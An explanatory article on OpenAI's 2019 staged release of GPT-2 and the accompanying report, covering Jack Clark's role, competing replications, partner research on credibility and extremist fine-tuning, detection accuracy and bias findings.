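# Jack Clark and OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2 in stages

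## What is the report, and what was Jack Clark's part in it?

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* is a report on GPT-2, a program that writes text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, published the report in August 2019 and revised it that November. The company had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because its staff worried that people might misuse them. It then released them one at a time over nine months. In the report, OpenAI's staff and several outside partners describe the staged release and what they learned during it about misuse, detection and bias. They also recommend ways for other AI developers to handle research that could do harm.

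Jack Clark, the third of the report's fifteen authors, was OpenAI's policy director at the time. He later co-founded Anthropic, a competing AI company that withheld one of its own models from the general public in April 2026. That is a large part of why people still argue about GPT-2.

### How GPT-2 works

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a given stretch of text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that announced GPT-2, describes its training. The researchers collected 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, by following links posted on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points of approval from other users. The model then repeatedly predicted the next word in this text, and a training program adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its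 predictions.

The model writes by starting from a prompt, computing probabilities for the next word, adding one word and repeating. The rule for choosing each word is called the sampling method. Always taking the most likely word tends to produce flat, repetitive text, so users normally have the program choose partly at random. Top-K sampling with K set to 40 draws from the 40 most likely words. Nucleus sampling draws from as many of the most likely words as it takes to reach a chosen share of the total probability. The sampling method affects how easily people and software can recognise synthetic text, meaning text that a language model wrote.

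GPT-2 could translate and summarise crudely without being trained specifically for either task, because web pages contain examples of people doing both. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it got 70.7% right, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. Its prose was less dependable. OpenAI found that about half the samples were reasonable when the prompt concerned something widely discussed on the web, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. These abilities are unremarkable now, but a machine that could stay coherent for a page was new in 2019.

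OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million (124M), 355M, 774M and 1.5 billion (1.5B) parameters. In its early posts, OpenAI listed the first three as 117M, 345M and 762M, which are older counts for the same models. Larger models produce longer, more coherent text and more often give a usable result for a given prompt.

OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights, the file that holds a model's trained parameter values. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on their own machine without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI's example was a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given product category and star rating. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who abuses it, but it cannot stop someone who has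 a copy of published weights, because deleting the original file does not delete the copies. A developer that delays publication can therefore still publish later, but it cannot undo publication.

Even with the weights withheld, a well-equipped group could replicate GPT-2, that is, train an equivalent model, by following the description in OpenAI's technical paper. OpenAI acknowledged in the February post that some researchers could already do this. It argued only that withholding the weights would reduce the number who did so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences.

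### Four releases in nine months

An appendix to the report gives the sequence.

| 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | A blog post and the technical paper |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from the larger models, part of the training text, and a simple detector |
| August | 774M | A blog post and the first version of the report |
| November | 1.5B | A blog post, the revised report and updated documentation |

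A detector here is a program that estimates whether a text is synthetic. OpenAI thought in May that outsiders could use the sample outputs to start building better detectors before they had the largest models. That month it also began giving selected researchers private access to the two unreleased models under legal agreements. It called this arrangement partnership-based sharing.

### What OpenAI said in February

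People usually remember GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI called "too dangerous to release". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an article from 2026, puts the phrase in quotation marks and attributes it to the company. The February post does not contain it. OpenAI wrote there that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and it listed four that it could imagine:

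- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- abusive or faked posts on social media, produced automatically
- spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money

OpenAI hedged the decision heavily in the post. It called the decision an experiment and wrote of the choice to withhold that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It did feel sure that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms, the shared expectations about what to publish, when, and after what checks. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had argued over such norms for years, and OpenAI hoped its own case would give AI researchers something concrete to argue about. It also cited its charter from the previous year, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

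The misquotation matters when judging the decision. A company that declares a model too dangerous owes its readers evidence of the danger, and OpenAI had very little. It had a list of plausible abuses and some striking samples, and it openly admitted doubt. One can still think that was too weak a basis for withholding a scientific result, but OpenAI did not make the claim people tend to mock.

In February OpenAI published the smallest model and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the other models' weights. It said it would discuss the strategy publicly in six months, but did not promise to release anything more. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in its May update to the post, to mean releasing a family of models gradually, with pauses to study the effects. Even then, it only hoped that further research would give it the confidence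 to publish the larger models.

The report describes staged release as the plan from February onward, while The Decoder says OpenAI revised its original position in May. The Decoder's account seems to fit the published statements better, because someone reading the post in February could not have known that a series of releases had begun. It is harder to say what OpenAI's staff privately intended, and the promise to revisit the strategy after six months is compatible with either account.

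### Two versions, two lists of authors

The August version of the report had eight authors and the November version fifteen. Five of the seven new authors came from OpenAI's partner institutions. Two had run surveys at Cornell University on whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and three, from a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had fine-tuned the model on extremist writing. Their results went into the revised text and its appendices. In the first version, the authors had reported that the 774M model sometimes wrote better than the 1.5B model, but after further work they concluded that the 1.5B model was generally better.

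The report lists its authors in descending order of contribution. Irene Solaiman is first, Miles Brundage second and Clark third, all three then at OpenAI. Clark therefore contributed a large share but was not the main author, and the practice of calling it "Jack Clark's report" is unfair to Solaiman in particular.

Clark also signed both earlier statements, the February post and the May update. Only Brundage, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu joined him in signing both statements and the report. Radford and Wu are listed first and second on the technical paper on GPT-2.

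### Clark as OpenAI's public voice

Clark worked as a reporter for seven or eight years, finishing at Bloomberg and *Businessweek*, before he moved into AI. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, prepared for his appearance before a House subcommittee in April 2018, Clark (2018) gave his title as strategy and communications director. By June 2019 he was policy director. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the House Science Committee's official record of a hearing that month, also lists him as a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a member of a think-tank task force on AI and national security, and one of the people helping to run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field.

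He testified to Congress twice that June. The first hearing, on the 13th, was mostly about deepfakes, which are video and audio that software has altered to show people doing or saying things they never did. In the transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), Clark approaches the GPT-2 question rather gently. He did not name the model in his opening remarks. He told the members that "science runs on openness" and that this needed preserving, but that researchers should consider other ways of releasing technology and discuss it with people first.

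Clark's written statement for the same hearing, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019), is much more specific and is the best source for how he explained the decision while it was still in progress. In it, he recounted that OpenAI's staff had tried many kinds of prompt before the announcement. A prompt in the style of a news report tended to produce something like a news report, and a fictional one could produce something like a children's story. This range worried them because the same model might produce fake news, imitate a person who had written a lot online, or fill social networks with propaganda.

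Clark then conceded that they had no systematic way to produce evidence about the threat, or to weigh it against the model's value to other scientists. He wrote that they chose caution anyway, partly to start a conversation about publication norms and partly to learn by trying some out. He described staged release and partnerships as prototypes that OpenAI hoped to "evangelize" among AI researchers and policymakers. He also suggested that the government pay for studies of how other fields, such as gene editing and nuclear materials, anticipate the misuse of their work. The doubt in this account closely matches the doubt in the February post, which is some reason to think it was real and not just politeness.

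At the hearing, Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, asked the witnesses whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open-source, meaning free for anyone to take and use. David Doermann, who had run a media-forensics programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said they should, because adversaries would learn from such work anyway and the public needed the tools. Clark did not take up the question, though he was the only witness whose employer was then withholding a model, the full version of GPT-2.

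The second hearing, on 26 June, dealt with the ethics of AI more broadly. Clark told the House Science Committee that AI systems had become "good enough" to deploy widely, and that people should ask who they were good enough for. He described image classifiers that recognised products from rich countries but failed on products from poor ones, and face recognition that made more mistakes on darker skin. His opening statement did not mention GPT-2, but one demand in his testimony was related to the GPT-2 announcement. The February post had urged governments to measure the progress and social effects of AI, and Clark (2019) asked in the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* for the equivalent of a publicly funded weather-forecasting service for AI.

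Clark also gave a talk that year at the US Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that worked against foreign disinformation.

### Who made the decision?

OpenAI did not say in the posts or the report who decided to withhold the larger models. Clark did not say in his testimony either, writing throughout that "we" decided. OpenAI also did not say which author wrote which part of the report.

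Later writers describe Clark's role in different ways. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, a short post about Clark's retrospective essay, calls him a researcher at OpenAI, which is less specific than the role the congressional record gives him. The Decoder credits him with managing the communications side. The question mattered more in 2026, because Clark and Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, were by then both leading Anthropic. The techtrenches.dev blogger (*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*) credited Amodei in April with the decision to hold GPT-2 back. In June he withdrew this as "sloppy", attributed the decision to the policy team under Clark, and said Amodei had built the model.

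The correction may well be right, but the blogger cited no source for it, and the signatures only partly support it. Amodei signed the February post announcing the decision, as did Clark, Brundage, Radford, Wu, Daniela Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. His name is not on the May update or the report. This suggests that Clark and Brundage continued the release work after February while Amodei did not, at least not publicly. The signatures don't show who had the final say in February, when researchers and policy staff both signed.

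## How did staged release work, and what was the case for it?

OpenAI published GPT-2 one size at a time, starting with the smallest. After each release, it watched how people used the model while its own staff and a few outside researchers studied the larger ones in private. Then it decided whether to publish the next size. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from the small models to help decide whether to publish the large ones.

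Staff did most of their monitoring by reading websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, quotes a senior OpenAI employee on how undeveloped this work was in April 2019. A colleague had alarmed the employee by pointing out that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" on the research behind their decisions.

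When OpenAI published the 774M model in August, it planned to publish the 1.5B model within a few months. It warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change that plan.

Delaying a release makes sense only if the model has an ability that is both risky and new. Shevlane calls finding such an ability the identification problem. OpenAI concentrated on text generation because GPT-2 was clearly ahead of other models at it. A government could also use a language model to sort through intercepted messages, but existing models such as Google's BERT already did that about as well, so withholding GPT-2 to prevent this would have changed little.

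### What OpenAI weighed in May

In the May update to its original post, OpenAI listed some of the factors behind its decision to publish the 355M model:

- how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much of the work of producing text still fell to humans
- how likely other groups were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, plus experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
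- demonstrations of what the model could do, such as the Amazon review generator
- how much demand there was for beneficial uses
- advice from experts and other interested parties

OpenAI gave no thresholds for the factors on its list and did not say how much each one counted. It admitted that it was still uncertain about some of them. An outsider could not have used the list to work out whether OpenAI should release the 355M model in May, or what would have stopped the release.

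OpenAI did explain how it judged two of the factors. It thought the 355M model was riskier than the 124M one but much less risky than the 1.5B one, and it believed that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355M one. Withholding a model achieves little if others can readily make an equivalent, and by the autumn this was true of the largest model too.

### The agreement with outside researchers

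Four institutions studied the larger models before OpenAI released them to the public. Cornell worked on credibility, Middlebury on extremism, the University of Oregon on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. OpenAI gave each partner the model, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both.

Solaiman and colleagues printed a summary of the legal agreement in an appendix so that other organisations could adapt it. Each partner could use the model only for the research purposes listed in its agreement, and could not use it commercially or pass it to anyone else. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a full report at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner accepted unlimited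 liability, while OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited". Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

A safety veto has an obvious purpose, since a paper on fine-tuning a model to write extremist propaganda might also serve as instructions for doing so. But the partners were evaluating OpenAI's own model, their findings fed into its release decisions, and the summary names nobody other than OpenAI to judge what counts as a safety ground. A researcher who wants to keep access to the model also has some reason to be tactful. OpenAI did publish uncomfortable results from its partners, including Middlebury's work on propaganda, so it doesn't seem to have used the veto to protect its reputation. Readers can't fully check this, because they would never see a paper that OpenAI had blocked. The evaluators were also not entirely separate from the company, since five people from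 the partner institutions co-authored its report.

Researchers at Stanford proposed in 2022 that a neutral board should make release decisions. The company with the most at stake would then no longer judge safety itself, but someone would still have to persuade companies to accept the board's rulings.

### The argument for delay

OpenAI's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Larger models are easier to misuse than smaller ones.
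2. Delay gives researchers, companies and the public time to prepare.
3. Other groups will take long enough to build and publish equivalent models for that time to matter.
4. A developer should therefore publish the smaller models first and hold back the larger ones while people prepare.

The first premise is plausible within a single family of models, but size is a poor guide across families. GROVER, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained on news articles, produced believable news more reliably than GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to compare two different models' potential for misuse. The second premise depends on people using the time, and several groups began work on detectors during 2019. The third premise matters most, because the delay ends for everyone as soon as one group publishes.

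Another argument for staged release was that it would set an example for handling future high-stakes research, which would be useful even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Clark told a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, they will need many past examples of how to handle such research. No such examples existed within AI, he said, so OpenAI was creating one. The senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed said much the same, and described the decision to withhold as partly "a symbolic thing".

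### Who replicated GPT-2?

By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, two students at Brown University released one.

| 2019 | Group | Model | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | GROVER, with a largest version comparable to the largest GPT-2 | Gave the largest version to researchers who asked, then published it in September |
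| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | 1.5B | Announced that he would publish it, then decided against it |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University | 1.5B | Published it |
| August | The chip company NVIDIA | 8.3 billion parameters | Published the training code but kept the weights |
| September | The software company Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | Published it |

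Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model like the largest GPT-2 out of malicious actors' reach for about four to seven months. The Brown University release came just over six months after the February announcement. So for about the last ten weeks of OpenAI's schedule, anyone could download a model of roughly the same quality from another source.

Money was a smaller obstacle to replicating GPT-2 than it seemed. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of computing, but they spent most of it on ten training runs, and the first turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. Google provided the computing free because, according to Gokaslan, it wanted people to publish work that showed off its chips. It therefore had a commercial reason to speed up the replication that staged release was meant to slow. Its staff asked the students to release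 their model quietly.

Leahy's case best shows what restraint depended on. He had never used the relevant software, and he spent about 200 hours on the project and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which he also got free from Google. He assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He emailed the company, and the next day Clark and some of the GPT-2 researchers spoke to him and described how such a model might serve disinformation campaigns like Russia's during the annexation of Crimea. This changed his view somewhat, but he still planned to publish.

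The argument from misuse had failed to persuade Leahy, so a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very powerful AI safely, tried a different one. He told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage, but that OpenAI's caution mattered as an early step towards a norm the field would need once models became far more dangerous. This rehearsal argument persuaded Leahy at once, and he kept the model to himself. The public lost little, because he later found that his version performed significantly worse than the original, as he wrote in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*.

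Several companies also held back, but few seem to have done so because they shared OpenAI's worries. An employee of Hugging Face, which makes language software, told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed heavily from its work. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger but followed its lead out of respect. NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to the senior OpenAI employee. Courtesy and concern for reputation can sustain a norm for a while, particularly inside companies, where managers can stop a release, but they did not stop two students from publishing.

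The third premise therefore held for about six months against people who could not train their own model. Staged release probably offered little protection against a government. Solaiman and colleagues expected it to affect mainly actors with low or middling skills and resources. By November they accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated groups could replicate the model.

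OpenAI kept to its schedule even though others had released larger models since August. It acknowledged this in November and said it had continued in order to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, the case for staged release rested almost entirely on its value as practice for future releases.

### Three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues drew three recommendations for AI developers from the experience. The first was to build frameworks for weighing the harms and benefits of publication, with help from people outside AI. OpenAI's staff had found it difficult to weigh these, as the unweighted list from May suggests.

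Second, they proposed shared infrastructure for analysing risks. Negotiating a separate agreement with every partner was slow, so they suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to many models on the same terms, as some genetics consortia do with their data. They pointed out that every extra partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. They also worried that private sharing could disadvantage researchers who lack the computing power to train their own models.

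Finally, they wanted better channels of communication between organisations. Withholding a model achieves something only if other groups withhold theirs, and no group knows what the others are about to do. Before February, OpenAI could not tell whether or how soon another laboratory would publish something similar, and during the release it was largely unable to find out how far the replication projects had got. OpenAI explained that such conversations require people to talk frankly about proprietary systems, and that it often did not know whom to contact. Each researcher also has an incentive to publish first, and there are many researchers. Shevlane notes that the papers at one major machine-learning conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations.

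Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2, reached OpenAI's policy team and within days changed his mind about releasing his model. Gokaslan and Cohen, who also replicated it, emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but got no reply, and they never discussed their release with the policy team. Salesforce did not contact the policy team either.

OpenAI hoped that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, could provide some of the missing links. The two organisations hosted a dinner on publication norms in March 2019, where guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. In June they began a joint project on the subject. Solaiman and colleagues cited Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL as an example of a company trying out a process based on the project. This early result was awkward for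 OpenAI because CTRL was slightly larger than the model OpenAI was then withholding, which suggested that companies could follow a shared process and still reach different decisions.

### The objections of 2019

Critics had pointed out from the start that GPT-2 was easy to replicate. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work that others could copy so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

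Others called the staged release a publicity stunt. Shevlane explains well why that charge was hard to avoid. A laboratory that withholds a model has to claim that the model can do something new and powerful, which is also how laboratories claim scientific credit. OpenAI made the charge even harder to avoid by letting journalists try the full model while most researchers had only the smallest one.

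The most careful exchange was about the loss of openness, and it took place in the online publication The Gradient. Hugh Zhang, an editor there, distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, whereas a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know it exists, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang therefore wanted GPT-2 to be as widely known as possible. He added that other researchers need the code to check results and build on them, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it thought a delay was necessary.

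Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He argued that people cannot simply learn to distrust text, because they use language to make their claims and photographs mostly to support them. He was most worried about astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support. Fake comments against net neutrality sent to the US communications regulator had been detected because their wording was nearly identical, but a language model could word each one differently. Zelikman has the stronger argument here, because knowing that some comments are fake does not tell a reader which ones. But he conceded that someone would probably put an equivalent model online within a few months. He defended OpenAI's decision mainly because it gave lawmakers some time and let researchers debate norms while the stakes were low.

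Rowan Zellers, who led the GROVER project, objected that OpenAI was keeping the model from the people best placed to build defences. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, he argued that current models were too crude and too hard to steer to do much damage, and that a serious adversary would not need his weights because the largest GROVER cost only $35,000 to train. He said defenders needed the weights to study likely attacks and to build detectors, since a model that writes fake news can, with further training, become good at detecting it. His team gave the largest version to more than 30 research groups.

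Zellers first tried to work with OpenAI. He told Shevlane that the company offered his group a demonstration version of one of the middle-sized models, but they would not have had the weights or been able to change the sampling method, which they needed to do to test text that is harder to detect. So they built their own model. The Brown students also wanted at first to study GPT-2 but did not get access. By restricting researchers' access, OpenAI seems to have encouraged some of the replications that cut its delay short.

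Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a model helps people misuse it as well as defend against it, and that the defences can be overcome. Shevlane is also sceptical of Zellers's argument, because a detector protects nobody until websites agree to run it on their users' posts. Zellers was unhappy with how he had shared GROVER, because checking each applicant took a lot of time and his team had written the rules "in a completely unilateral way". He suggested that researchers might first examine the code of a smaller model, and reviewers would then vote on whether to release the full one.

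## What did the research on misuse, credibility and detection find?

The pauses between releases were useful only if OpenAI learned something that could change its next decision. During them, it looked for signs of misuse, had outsiders test whether readers believed GPT-2's stories, and tried to build software that could recognise them.

### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources:

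- People with little skill and few resources, acting out of ideology or curiosity. The standard example is the Twitter users who goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages.
- People with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for producing web spam.
- "Advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as teams working for a government.

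OpenAI's staff could monitor amateurs and moderately skilled programmers fairly well, because they often organise on public forums. Staff found talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no working tools. OpenAI thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved mostly understood too little about machine learning to carry out anything serious. In November, staff still found discussion of spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for either.

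Solaiman and colleagues could not watch the top tier in the same way. They thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but said that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with the model. A government planning a propaganda campaign would be very unlikely to discuss it on a public forum, so finding no such plans there reveals almost nothing about what the most capable actors are doing.

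The lack of observed misuse by amateurs is also hard to interpret. The delay may have worked, the smaller models may have been too poor to be worth abusing, or spammers may have been content with the methods they had. OpenAI could not tell these explanations apart because it had no comparison case in which it had published everything in February. The most informative period is probably the last ten weeks, when anyone could download the Brown University students' model and OpenAI still saw no significant misuse. That is weak evidence against the fear that publishing the weights would lead to widespread abuse. But ten weeks is a short time to build a tool, and Solaiman and colleagues expected serious misuse to start when somebody put an easy interface on a language model. They compared such an interface to LOIC, a program that let unskilled people join attacks on websites.

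### Did readers believe GPT-2's news stories?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two sets of surveys on this. They are easy to confuse because both used the same *New York Times* article about the United States seizing a North Korean cargo ship.

In the surveys of summer 2019, researchers picked GPT-2's best outputs by hand. They described the first survey in a *Foreign Affairs* article that Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They had the 355M model continue the first two paragraphs of a *Times* story 20 times and chose the three most convincing results. About 500 people then read the story's real opening, followed by either one of these three texts or the rest of the story. Of those who read the most successful synthetic text, 72% called it credible, compared with 83% for the real story. For the least successful text, the figure was 58%, and its readers were about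 as willing to share it on social media as readers of the real story were.

Kreps and McCain picked the stories by hand because a disinformation campaign would also throw away its worst output, but their filtering wasn't very strict. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the journal article that came out of this work, they removed stories with obvious factual errors, such as a congressional committee that does not exist or a claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong-un's father. Yet both errors appear in the texts that the same appendix lists as shown to readers. Many readers evidently overlooked them. The genuine opening must have helped, because every version began with two paragraphs of real reporting.

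Kreps and McCain repeated the exercise with the larger 774M and 1.5B models. People found hand-picked stories from these models credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for the real article.

The October study no longer used a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models from the article's first sentence, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read a different story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The credibility index is the sum of the three ratings, rescaled from 1 to 10.

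Suppose a reader gives a story 3 for believability, 2 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, for a total of 9. Subtracting 2 converts the totals, which run from 3 to 12, to an index from 1 to 10, so this story scores 7. The reader doubts the facts but still gives the story a respectable score because it is clear and sounds plausible. Many real respondents similarly noticed mistakes and explained them away, though one respondent objected that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

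| Model | Mean credibility index | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | – |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The 355M model scored significantly lower than the other two. The gap between the 774M and 1.5B models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more respondents. The 1.5B model's advantage came mainly from its best stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. In the open-ended answers, some readers suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the story had no human author.

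In November, OpenAI cited the small increase in credibility from the 774M model to the 1.5B model as a reason to publish the largest model. The 774M model had been public since August, so anyone could already use it to produce fake news with a credibility score of 6.72, and publishing the 1.5B model would add only the difference. This reasoning is sensible, but a developer who only compares each model with the one before it can approve a long series of small steps without asking whether the total increase is acceptable. OpenAI had also taken the larger step, from 355M to 774M, before it had the October results. When it announced that release in August, OpenAI said that the early Cornell findings, along with research on GROVER, made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

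A story can be credible without being persuasive. Kreps, McCain and OpenAI's Miles Brundage reported in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that readers' party allegiance affected how credible the synthetic stories seemed, and that reading them did little to change people's views on foreign policy. One short article is a weak test of propaganda, which usually works by repetition, but the result suggests that the credibility scores overstate the immediate danger.

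### Extremist propaganda

The Middlebury researchers studied a narrower risk, that an extremist group might fine-tune GPT-2 on its own literature. They fine-tuned four versions of the model, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. Each version's output mostly matched its ideology and used its vocabulary, but occasionally contradicted that ideology. The researchers measured this by counting characteristic words and checking whether software could sort the output by topic. They did not test whether the text would persuade anyone.

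The researchers also ran the output through the detector built on GROVER. It did much worse on text from the fine-tuned versions than on text from ordinary GPT-2, although the sample was small. But it almost never misclassified human writing as synthetic, which the researchers found somewhat reassuring. They argued that if such a detector flags even 1 or 2% of a network's posts, investigators have reason to suspect that the network uses a language model. That works only if the detector wrongly flags far less than 1% of human posts, because otherwise a network of human writers would look just as suspicious.

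### How well could software recognise GPT-2?

OpenAI tried three methods of detecting synthetic text. The simplest was a classifier that compared how often words and pairs of words occur in human and synthetic text. Zero-shot detection, which needs no extra training, used GPT-2 itself to calculate how probable a text was and flagged text that was unusually predictable. For the most elaborate method, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from web pages written by people.

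| Method | Text tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Unrestricted sampling | 88% on 124M, falling to 74% on 1.5B |
| Word counts | Top-K sampling (K = 40) | 97% on 124M, falling to 93% on 1.5B |
| Zero-shot | Top-K sampling (K = 40) | 83 to 85% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Output of the 1.5B model | About 95% |

Half the texts in the detection tests were synthetic, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and zero-shot detection was less accurate than a method based on word counts.

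The sampling method affects detection because it leaves a statistical trace. Top-K sampling with K set to 40 chooses each word from the 40 most likely, whereas people regularly use words outside that set. The synthetic text therefore contains too few surprising words, which even a crude classifier can detect. Unrestricted sampling can draw any word in proportion to its probability, so its word counts are much closer to those of human writing.

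A detector trained on text from one sampling method can also fail on text from others. When OpenAI trained RoBERTa on Top-K text from the 1.5B model, it was about 99% accurate on that model's Top-K text but about 50% accurate, no better than chance, on its unrestricted text. Training on nucleus samples gave 94 to 97% accuracy across all three methods. Someone trying to evade detection can choose the sampling method, so a detector has to handle all of them. They can also fine-tune the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, accuracy fell to 76% on output from a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Short texts are harder to classify too, and accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words.

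Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Daphne Ippolito's team in which human raters found Top-K text harder to spot than text from the other two methods. It contains fewer odd words, so it reads more smoothly. But Top-K text was also the easiest for software to detect, so a forger in 2019 had to choose between fooling readers and evading software.

GLTR, a tool that marks how predictable each word in a passage is, raised untrained readers' accuracy at detecting synthetic text from 54% to 72%. It was better at showing that a text was probably synthetic than at reassuring readers that a person wrote it.

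These results also weaken Zellers's argument that defenders need a generator's weights. His team's largest GROVER model recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy, but OpenAI found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did. RoBERTa had to be trained on samples of that output, which OpenAI had been publishing since May, but it didn't need the weights. Outsiders did still need the weights to test new sampling methods or fine-tuned versions.

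### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

If 1% of a website's million posts are synthetic, it has 10,000 synthetic posts and 990,000 human ones. A detector that misclassifies 5% of each would catch 9,500 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only about 16% of the posts it flags would be synthetic.

| Error rate in each direction | Synthetic posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
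|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

This problem arises because synthetic posts are rare. In OpenAI's tests, where half the texts were synthetic, the same detector would have been correct for 95% of the posts it flagged. The table shows why OpenAI said in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate.

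In November OpenAI said that its detector, which had a 95% detection rate, was not good enough to use alone. It published the detector anyway to help researchers, though it admitted that forgers could use it to check their own work. Solaiman and colleagues trusted metadata more. This is information about a post other than its words, such as how quickly someone typed it or how many accounts share an internet address. Platforms already used such signals against human spammers, and the signals don't become less useful as language models write better.

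### Bias

OpenAI also probed the 774M and 1.5B models for bias by giving them short prompts and sorting at least 100 continuations of each. The models usually made criminals male, described police suspects mostly as white or black, and associated God with Christianity. In their stories, male victims were more often shot or beaten, while female victims more often suffered sexual violence. The two models did not differ significantly in these patterns. When given a sentence in Bangla, the 1.5B model used Bangla characters more often than the smaller model, but the characters frequently didn't form words. OpenAI called the probes preliminary and published the findings with the model to warn users.

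### How well do people recognise synthetic text now?

Most people are still bad at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers many experiments in which readers, including experts, scored near chance. In one of them, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of the human ones. Training seems to help only a little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which training raised accuracy to about 55%.

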